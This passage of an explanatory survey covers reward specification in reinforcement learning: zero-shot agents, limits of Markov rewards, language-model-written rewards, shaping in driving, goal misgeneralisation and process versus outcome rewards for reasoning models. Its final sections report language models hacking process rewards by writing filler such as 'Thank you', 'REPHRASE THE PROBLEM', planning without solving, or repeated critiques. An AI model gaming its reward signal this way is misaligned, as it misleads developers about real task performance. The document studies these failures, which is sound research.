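by averaging over stored experience. Substituting both expressions into the sum gives Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z) · z. During training, the method defines π_z as the policy that always takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z) · z. The agent is therefore following a policy that takes the best action according to its own value function, which makes it optimal by the Bellman equation.

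The agent can use z = B(target) to reach a target. To avoid certain states on the way, it can subtract a multiple of the sum of B over those states. A trained goal-conditioned policy can't take the avoidance requirement as input. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) describes the aim as an agent that responds immediately to commands such as "fetch this object while avoiding that area", and reports scores approaching those of agents trained on the test reward.

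Such an agent can still fail when the reward is sparse. If the agent receives the reward only as samples, and none of the sampled states is a success, every r in the average is 0, so z is 0 and all actions look equally good. Somebody has to describe the rewarded state or provide an example of it. The method also doesn't solve exploration, as Touati and Ollivier note, since the training data must already cover the environment well.

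*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that doing this exactly requires at least as many numbers in each list as there are pairs of states and actions, which is 10 for the corridor and infinitely many for a robot arm. With fewer, the error in the estimated optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

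They also found that training may not converge, because F and B depend on the policies and the policies depend on F. Their simpler version learns the representations for the fixed policy that produced the data, then improves that policy by a single step. In small test problems its errors were 100,000 times smaller, and across 10 control domains it performed 24% better on average. This gain came from no longer trying to represent optimal behaviour for every reward, which suggests that trying to do so hurt performance more than it helped.

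Researchers now call such agents behavioural foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they usually turn a reward into a policy, using linear regression to find the weights z that best reproduce the reward from the agent's learned features. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that this is exact when the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The restriction on successor features therefore remains, although the features are now learned. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) explains that the same policy can also be given a goal by setting z to the direction from the current state's features to the goal's features.

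The features may not need elaborate training. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns them by predicting future states in a compressed form, with a term that keeps the features distinct. It reports results competitive with those of methods that estimate the successor measure.

Data coverage matters more. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to follow many rewards without further learning, using recordings of human movement to keep its behaviour natural. The humanoid struggles with movements unlike the recordings, such as those on the ground. It also senses only its own body, so it could plausibly take on a new balancing task, but no choice of reward would let it navigate a room or handle objects.

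### Goals given in language

A sentence can describe each of the four tasks, which makes language an attractive goal space. Liu and colleagues' examples include instructions such as "go to blue torch" and a fixed set of relations such as "close" and "above". The agent needs the words converted to numbers, either by a pretrained language model or by a network that learns along with the policy.

"Cross the room without breaking anything" is easy to write, but the agent still needs a test of whether it succeeded. A simple program can check each goal in a fixed set of relations, but for free text the test has to come from a person or another model, as when Xu and colleagues used a vision-language model to relabel robot videos. Language lets people state more tasks, but it does not supply the other requirements listed in the table.

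### Tasks that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks no suitable Markov reward exists, so the assumption made so far, that a suitable reward exists, does not always hold. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and the next state) and not on what happened earlier. Nearly all the rewards in this field are Markov.

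One example has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so a policy that uses the same action twice is also optimal. No Markov reward can therefore make the two acceptable policies better than the two unacceptable ones. Nor can a Markov reward express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because any reward that makes all four directions optimal also makes it optimal to mix them.

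*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward only if it contains every policy that picks from a list of permitted actions in each state. So no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" the only optimal policy.

These cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. A designer can check a task with a linear program, which either produces a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so a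 designer may not be able to reuse a reward in a new environment.

In practice, this limit is often less serious than it sounds. A designer who would accept any direction can pick one, such as east. Borsa and colleagues point out that it is easy to write a reward for a single deterministic policy by penalising every action that differs from it. The limit is serious when the right action depends on events that the state doesn't record, such as whether the baby woke up.

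Potential-based shaping can't help with these tasks because it doesn't change which policies are optimal. A goal test can't help either, because it is a function of the state, and neither can an agent pretrained for any Markov reward. The remedy is to add memory to the state. For example, if the state includes the agent's first move, a reward can penalise any later change of direction. Reward machines add memory systematically, using a small set of internal states that record which events have occurred. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a task that a reward machine can express but a Markov reward can't, in which doing A then B, or B then A, is better than doing either one twice.

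### Does shaping still need an expert?

The usual criticism of shaping is that an expert has to design a progress measure for every task, but language models can now write one from a description. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by having Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions as code and training PPO agents on them.

Two mistakes recurred. In the first, called reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for success. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles, much like the bicycle in 1998, and completed the task about 5% of the time. In the second, the language model got the environment's interface wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

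The researchers then added up to three rounds of repair. After a trial run of 500 episodes, the language model received the success rate, the average reward and a warning about the likely mistake, and it rewrote the function. These are the average success rates over 10 runs:

| Task | No shaping | First version | After repair | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8: find a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
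| KeyCorridor: a similar search along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap: reach the goal without touching lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms: find the goal in one of four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The gains are large on the first two tasks, which have clear stages that a program can recognise. Extra training doesn't explain these gains, since agents without shaping reached only 4.7% and 12.9% with the same total number of episodes. On LavaGap, the avoidance task, every shaped reward did worse than no shaping.

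A different problem arose in Hopper, an ongoing task in which a one-legged robot has to keep hopping forwards and there is no moment of success. Because reward was high while the success rate was 0, the automatic check flagged reward hacking in every round, which led the language model to remove parts of the reward that were working. The agent's return was 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained for the same number of episodes on the standard reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the check with one that follows the trend in the return, which stopped the false alarms but did not improve performance in Hopper.

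It is less clear that the rounds of repair caused the successes. When the first prompt described the interface fully and listed the common mistakes, first versions were much better, and repair made no statistically significant difference in any of six comparisons across three language models. This suggests that expert knowledge still matters, but much of it can go into one general list of warnings and a good description of the environment. None of these rewards is potential-based, so a mistake in the code can change which policy is optimal.

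VLM-PBRS, introduced in June 2026 in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoids that risk. It gives a small vision-language model pairs of camera images from the agent's own experience and a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A second network learns to score each image in line with those answers. The method squashes the score to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by 0.9 to get the potential. The task reward of 1 is therefore always larger than the potential the agent gives up by finishing. Whenever the scores change, the method recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

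The models' answers were not very accurate, ranging from 47.7% correct for opening a drawer to 75.3% for opening a microwave. Always choosing the second image would have been right 49.5% of the time. On the four tabletop tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of the order of the images. Even so, agents learned faster than with the sparse reward on all five of the tasks where accuracy was above chance. On pressing a button, where accuracy was 59.4%, they also did better than agents trained with a dense reward written by people. When the same kind of model supplied the reward directly instead of a potential, agents did about as well on two of the five tasks and worse on the other three.

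In another test, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a labeller whose accuracy they could set. Labels that were at least 60% accurate clearly sped up learning. Even when every label was wrong, agents started more slowly but eventually did better than agents trained with the sparse reward. The paper suggests that the changing rewards made the agents explore more. Some of the benefit may therefore come from added exploration rather than accurate labels of progress, and a comparison with a novelty bonus would have helped to separate these effects.

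A person still has to provide the sparse reward, the description and a suitable camera view. For two kitchen tasks, the researchers had to reword the description, once because the light switch was in an unusual place and once to specify which burner they meant. Progress also has to be visible in a single image, which can show a pole's angle but not how fast it is falling.

When a model judges progress, shaping no longer needs a new formula for every task, but it depends on generalisation as much as a UVFA does. That generalisation happens in the model, which has learned from vast numbers of images and texts, rather than in the agent's value function. It can fail here too, as when the vision-language model did no better than chance on a bright green drawer and a black door with an oddly shaped handle, possibly because its training data included too few similar objects.

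## Whether the agent ends up pursuing the task that was specified

An agent that learns quickly and reaches new goals may still do something its designer didn't want. To see where this goes wrong, it helps to keep three things apart:

- The intention is what the designer wants to happen.
- The written task is the reward function or goal test that the designer gives to the learning algorithm.
- The learned goal is what the trained policy pursues, judged by its behaviour in situations that training didn't cover.

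A bad shaping term makes the specified task wrong. If the corridor's designer gives a bonus for every step right, an agent that paces back and forth forever is doing exactly what it is rewarded for. Bad generalisation can give the agent the wrong goal even when the task is specified correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple way to tell the two failures apart. An agent that exploits a badly written reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on its training reward once the situation changes.

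### Different rewards for the same task

Two reward functions can look different and still specify the same task. The main example is rewards that differ only by a potential term. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in tasks without a time limit, such rewards are guaranteed to rank behaviours in the same order only if the behaviours share the same distribution of starting states.

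Shaped returns are comparable only between attempts that begin in the same place. In the corridor, walking to the goal gives a return of 0.6561 from cell 0 and 1 from cell 4. With minus the distance to the goal as the potential, the same walks give 5.6561 and 2, so their order reverses even though neither walk has improved.

It also follows that nobody should compare two reward functions number by number. The corridor's shaped rewards range from −0.8 to 2 and its sparse rewards are all 0 or 1, yet the task is the same. Muslimani and colleagues compare the rankings instead. A person ranks pairs of attempts, the reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns, and a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures the agreement:

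(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

Their example is a car whose reward function gives a return of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, for a score of 4/6, or 0.67.

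In a study of 11 practitioners, participants choosing between two reward functions picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. However, the "expert" ranking behind the score came from the task's true performance measure, so the study measures the benefit of a correct ranking but not the effort of producing one. Older measures of the distance between reward functions have a stricter requirement, a known correct reward function to compare with.

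Potentials also limit what inverse reinforcement learning can recover, because behaviour that is optimal under one reward is equally optimal under that reward plus any potential term. This ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to reproduce good behaviour. Langosco and colleagues describe a worse kind, in which the observed behaviour fits two rewards that would require different behaviour in other environments. Suppose cell 5, the last in the corridor, is painted red and an observer watches the agent walk there. The agent may be pursuing the red cell or the last cell, and the observer cannot tell which by watching it only in that corridor. An agent that learns from reward in that corridor faces the same ambiguity about its task.

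### How designers shape rewards in practice

Most shaped rewards in use don't have the potential-based form, which can matter a lot in self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning. At least 13 used shaping, such as rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty on changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

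They studied ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, but only two of those eight acknowledged it. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the optimal policy.

Knox and colleagues then compared the return for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the return for staying parked. Nine of the reward functions contained enough detail to compute both returns, and seven of those gave a higher return to the drive that ended in a crash.

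Knox's slides on this result, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how this can happen. A car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 for crashing ends with 3, while a parked car ends with 0. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this. If the potential is the number of steps of progress and falls to 0 when the episode ends, then, ignoring discounting, the crash also cancels the 4 already earned, leaving the car with −1, which is worse than parking. A collision penalty that is too small can cause the same failure even without shaping.

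The two reward functions that passed still tolerated a lot of crashing. For any reward function, one can work out how often a car may crash before parking becomes the better choice. With returns of 10, 0 and −50, the break-even point is five successful drives per crash. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The most cautious would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

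A realistic collision penalty might teach an unskilled driving agent never to move. Knox and colleagues argue that this is a learning problem and shouldn't be solved by changing the task. The designer can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

All eight research groups that described their design process had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at what it did and adjusted the reward. This is probably why Knox and colleagues found no driving agents that went round in circles like the bicycle. Someone would have noticed that behaviour and patched the reward, whereas subtler faults are easier to miss.

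Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design rewards by trial and error for an agent on a small grid. The agent had to spend as much time as possible not hungry. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Food and water were in different corners. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

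A sparse reward of 1 for each step without hunger was enough for every available learning algorithm, but 97% of the participants added shaping. Of the final reward functions, 83% had an optimal policy that did the task as well as possible when food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was a misunderstanding about what a reward does. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed, without working out what the rewards would add up to over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps and never eating, even though the ranking seems sensible.

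Trial and error also fitted rewards to particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easier layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. A separate experiment ranked 5,196 reward functions by their results, and the ranking with a discount of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking with 0.8. The study covers one toy task and one-hour sessions, and some participants were undergraduates. Still, about half of the participants got the task wrong, even though it was far simpler than driving.

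Advocates of shaping can fairly answer that none of these rewards used the method they recommend. Knox advises writing the task reward first, without any hints, and keeping the shaping in a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls, the agent is learning to collect the shaping reward.

### What a goal test leaves out

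A goal test contains no hints that the designer could get wrong, but it also doesn't specify how the agent should reach the goal. In one of Liu and colleagues' single-goal experiments, a robot arm had to move a block from a red bin to a blue one, and its only instruction was a picture of the finished state. In one training run, the arm learned to push the block flush against the wall of the red bin and flick it across. In another, it usually grasped the block, lifted it and dropped it gently into the blue bin. In a third, it chose between the two methods depending on whether the block started near the wall.

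All three policies completed the task as written, since the goal state specified where the block should end up but not how it should get there. Liu and colleagues present the variety as a sign of creativity, which is reasonable for a plastic block. If the object were a glass, the designer would care a great deal which policy training produced, and here that depended on the random seed.

Potential-based shaping wouldn't fix this, because flicking would stay optimal if it was optimal before. A designer who wants gentle handling has to change the task itself, as with the vase on the way to the door. Knox and colleagues argue more generally that leaving an outcome out of a reward amounts to being indifferent to it.

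An agent can also earn the reward by accident, without following its instructions. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal and Norouzi, 2019) describes an agent that can't see its maze and has to follow written commands such as "Right, Up, Up, Right". It receives 1 if it ends at the goal and 0 otherwise. In an open grid, all six orderings of two steps right and two steps up end in the same cell and earn the same reward, but only one follows the instructions. An agent that learns the wrong behaviour from this reward is likely to fail on new instructions, where walls may block routes that depart from them.

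Their remedy is a second reward, learned from features of the agent's actions and meant to separate purposeful successes from lucky ones. The method adjusts this reward to maximise the trained agent's performance on held-out problems. On two benchmarks for answering questions from tables, it improved on earlier results by 1.2% and 2.4%. The gains are small, but the method is interesting because its extra reward improves the learned goal, whereas the usual worry is that extra reward terms make the specified task worse.

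Relabelling deliberately counts accidental outcomes as successes. When a shot misses, for example, the place where the puck landed becomes the goal. This does no harm when the goal is only a place. If the goal also describes how to act, such as "follow these commands" or "put it down gently", the new label has to be true of the whole attempt, not just its last state.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

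Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level.

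Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that runs through a level often bumps into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games:

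- A mouse trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although it could use only half.

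The third case resembles a shaping failure, except that nobody had written a reward for keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a proxy, a goal that usually goes along with the real one, when the proxy is simpler or comes up more often. Keys come up more often than opened chests. A sparse reward may therefore lead an agent to learn a denser goal on its own, much as it leads designers to add a denser reward.

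Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation only if it is competent. Langosco and colleagues judge this by whether some goal explains the agent's path better than an aimless policy does. In a small grid, they estimated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was goal-directed when its path led neatly to the goal's old position. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when the starting point moved.

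PPO trains a value function alongside its policy. In CoinRun, this value function was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the policy had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall that the value function favoured. If someone used this value function as a shaping potential in a new level, it would guide the next agent to the wall, even though collecting the coin would remain optimal under potential-based shaping.

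### How common the revealing cases have to be

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The mouse needed more variation, and kept relying on the corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region.

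Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few revealing levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy then has an average return at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the policy is within ε of the best average return, the proxy policy meets this criterion whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if revealing levels make up 1% of training, a policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best could still be pursuing the proxy.

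Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging the agent by its regret, the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible on a level. An adversary chooses the training levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to keep that maximum regret low. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that a policy within ε of the optimum on this measure is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels it might later meet.

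In their experiments, ordinary training on a fixed mix produced the wrong goal in two of three games until revealing levels made up about 10% of the mix. In the third game, 1% was enough. With regret-based training, 1% was also enough in the game with the mouse and the corner. The strongest version of regret-based training, which edited levels and knew the best possible return on each, was robust at every proportion above zero that they tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

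That version used information that designers normally lack. When the adversary had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because the agent seldom did well on the revealing levels by chance. If the original mix contained no revealing levels, the adversary could find them only when its edits could create them.

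An agent's training history also affects which proxy it prefers. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, 96 of them on one object and then on another. It then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes not seen in training. The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. When the researchers gave every object a single score for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring one, they were right for 89.7% of held-out pairs.

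Agents trained on one object and then another kept their preferences for features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being crosses, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Swapping the order of the objects could therefore change what the agents ended up pursuing, even though both specified tasks stayed the same. This matters for any agent that practises on easy goals before a hard one.

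Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Designers can't yet rely on a simple rule to predict which feature a network will favour. The 2026 paper instead uses a model with far fewer variables than the network to predict an agent's preferences from the sequence of tasks it trained on. The model predicted them well, even for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to, but only in these deliberately simple mazes.

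### Giving the agent its goal as an input

The CoinRun agent received no description of its goal and had to learn it from reward. A universal policy receives its goal as an input, but it can still pursue a different goal, depending on how the network processes that input.

Suppose each cell in the corridor has its own colour and the goal is given as a colour. During training, cell 5 is always red, so the network can learn "red" as either "find the red cell" or "go to cell 5", and both readings succeed in every training episode. Relabelling doesn't separate them, because an attempt that ends in the green cell 3 gets the label "green", which fits both "find the green cell" and "go to cell 3". If someone then repaints the corridor so that cell 2 is red and cell 5 is blue, the goal "red" leads to cell 2 under the first reading and cell 5 under the second.

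A network can also partly ignore its goal input. The agent in Agarwal and Norouzi's maze receives full written instructions but can collect reward without following them. Zhou and colleagues' policies, trained mostly on distant goals, made little use of the goal even when it was close. Training encourages a network to use the goal input only if ignoring it reduces the reward.

Even so, a goal input is useful. If an agent practises going to every cell from the same start, "always go right to the end" fails on most of its goals, so the agent can't succeed by learning that proxy. The designer can also keep the environment fixed, change only the goal and see whether the behaviour changes to match. The CoinRun agent had no goal input to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Starace in 2023 that tries to use written task descriptions to push a network towards the intended reading. The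 colour example suggests that this will work best where the training levels, or what the network has already learned about language, separate the possible readings.

### Finding the fault

These failures call for different kinds of search:

| Failure | Score on the written reward | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | High | In the reward function, before training |
| A goal test that leaves something out | High | In the ways the agent reaches the goal |
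| Accidental success | High in training, often low on new tasks | In the successful attempts, and on held-out instructions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High in training, low in new situations | In environments that separate the goal from its proxies |

One way for a designer to check a reward function on paper is to try to solve for a potential. In the corridor, each step right earns a bonus of 1. A step left from cell 0 leaves the agent in cell 0 and earns no bonus, so 0.9Φ(0) − Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(0) must be 0. A step right from cell 0 earns 1, so 0.9Φ(1) = 1 and Φ(1) is about 1.11. A step left from cell 1 should then carry a penalty of about 1.11, but the designer's reward function gives none, so no potential fits. Without that penalty, the agent gains a net bonus each time it loops between cells 0 and 1.

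Failing this check doesn't prove that a reward is harmful. In a small task, the designer can then compute the optimal policy under the shaped reward and see whether it does the real task, as Booth and colleagues did to grade their participants. For a large task, Knox and colleagues suggest taking an attempt that contains some unwanted behaviour, editing that behaviour out and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

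Nobody can check a learned goal this way, because it isn't written anywhere. The designer has to guess what the proxy might be and build a situation in which pursuing it leads to different behaviour from pursuing the intended goal. Researchers had to make the wall permeable to show that the CoinRun agent was going right and not to the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept a maze's walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions, mapping where the mouse would and wouldn't go for it. Testing only on held-out goals can miss the problem. In the painted corridor, an agent could pass a test on every unseen colour as long as the paint stayed where it was.

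Advocates of shaping count this in their favour. Their mistakes are in a written reward function, so a careful reader can find them before the robot runs, and the potential-based form rules out the worst ones. Advocates of goal generalisation reply that a shaped agent is also a network and can learn the wrong goal just as easily. Adding a potential for distance to the coin wouldn't have corrected the CoinRun agent, because the coin was at the end of every training level. Training on varied goals removes some of these coincidences, but only for the features that somebody thought to vary.

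The regret-based adversary does part of that search, but the specified reward must be correct even in the rare levels it finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such corner cases. If the reward function scores a crash higher than a parked car, the adversary will calculate regret from those scores, and the agent will get extra practice at crashing.

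## Step rewards and outcome rewards in training language models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on a very large scale, and they face the same choice as the designer of the corridor. They can reward only the final answer, or they can also reward steps on the way to it.

Here the language model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next step of the working, and the new state is the old text with that step added. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines two kinds of reward for this setting. An outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward adds up scores for the intermediate steps,

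R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where each score depends on the prompt and the working up to that step.

An outcome reward is a sparse reward based on whether the final answer is right. It is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. Process rewards usually come from a process reward model, a second network trained to score steps. People can label the training data by marking each step right or wrong, but this is expensive. A computer can also generate the labels by finishing a partial solution many times and counting how often the final answer is right, which estimates a value function.

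### Rewarding progress towards a correct answer

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should measure how much the step changes the chance of eventually getting the right answer. They measure this chance with a separate language model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. Suppose the prover's success rates on one problem are as follows (the numbers are invented):

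| Point in the response | Prover's chance of success | Progress made by the step |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.4 | – |
| After step 1, a useful substitution | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| After step 2, a slip in the algebra | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| After step 3, a correction and the right answer | 1 | +0.5 |

If the potential Φ is the prover's chance of success and γ is 1, each entry in the last column equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Setlur and colleagues also start from potential functions.

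The method departs from potential-based shaping in two ways. First, the final potential depends on whether the answer is correct, instead of always being 0. The three scores add up to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and a response that ended in a wrong answer would total −0.4. With a final potential of 0, every response to this problem would total −0.4. This difference is harmless by itself, because the extra reward only counts the outcome a second time.

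The second departure matters more. Potential-based shaping leaves the comparison between actions unchanged only if each step gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with

Q^π(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a),

where Q^π is the chance that the model in training goes on to succeed, A^μ is the step's own progress under the prover, and α is a weight. Later progress doesn't enter the second term. Suppose the model would succeed 50% of the time after step X and 40% after step Y, but the prover's progress is −0.1 for X and +0.2 for Y. With α = 1, X scores 0.4 and Y scores 0.6, so training favours the step that is worse for the model. Policy invariance therefore doesn't hold, and the method depends on a prover that mostly agrees with the model about which steps help.

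The prover must also differ from the model. If they are the same, the update is equivalent to training on outcomes alone, because the learning algorithm already compares each step with the model's average. A prover that almost always fails or almost always succeeds gives nearly every step a score of 0. One way to get a prover of moderate strength is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right, which raises a success rate of q to 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. A step that raises q from 0.1 to 0.2 then scores 0.25 with K = 4 but only 0.03 with K = 32.

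On a set of competition mathematics problems, two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, were over 7% more accurate when trained with this reward than with outcome rewards, and training needed about a sixth as much experience. The best prover for both was the smaller model as it was before reinforcement learning.

When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Rephrasing doesn't change that chance, but it still received a positive reward. This resembles the corridor agent that received V* as a plain reward, except that here answering correctly would have scored higher, and training got stuck before reaching that higher score.

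### Why DeepSeek rewarded only outcomes

DeepSeek made the best-known decision against process rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained one, using GRPO with 16 answers to each question. A simple rule-based reward depended on whether mathematical answers matched a key and programs passed test cases, and a second reward encouraged the model to put its working between markers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

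DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gives three reasons for abandoning them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and it cautions that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

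The third reason applies to outcome rewards as well as step rewards. DeepSeek also avoided learned models for judging the outcomes of reasoning tasks, so it was choosing rules over learned models as much as outcome rewards over step rewards. For helpfulness, which no rule can check, it used a learned reward, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

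### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested both rewards within one training system. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using answer checks, a process reward model, or both. In the combined version, only a tenth of the problems had an answer key. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

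| Starting model | Before training | Answer checks | Step scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as answer checks, and runs with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. The combination did best, but its largest gain, on one model, comes almost entirely from the AMC23 benchmark, where it scored 82.5 and the others 60. On the other four benchmarks, that model's averages under the three methods all lie between 45 and 46. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which favours runs that later went wrong.

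The runs with only step scores went wrong. Around step 270 of the main run, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write things like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing, because the process reward model scored each step without information about whether anything would follow. With a different baseline calculation, the model put its whole answer into one very long step.

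These results also depended on using the lowest score of any step instead of the usual sum of rewards. With the sum, training collapsed by training step 25, as the model learned to write high-scoring planning without ever solving the problem. As with the bicycle, good scores along the way added up to more reward than finishing. A response can keep adding material that scores well, although it can't return to an earlier state as a circling bicycle can, because its text only grows. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar case in which a model that wrote critiques kept repeating the same ones, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

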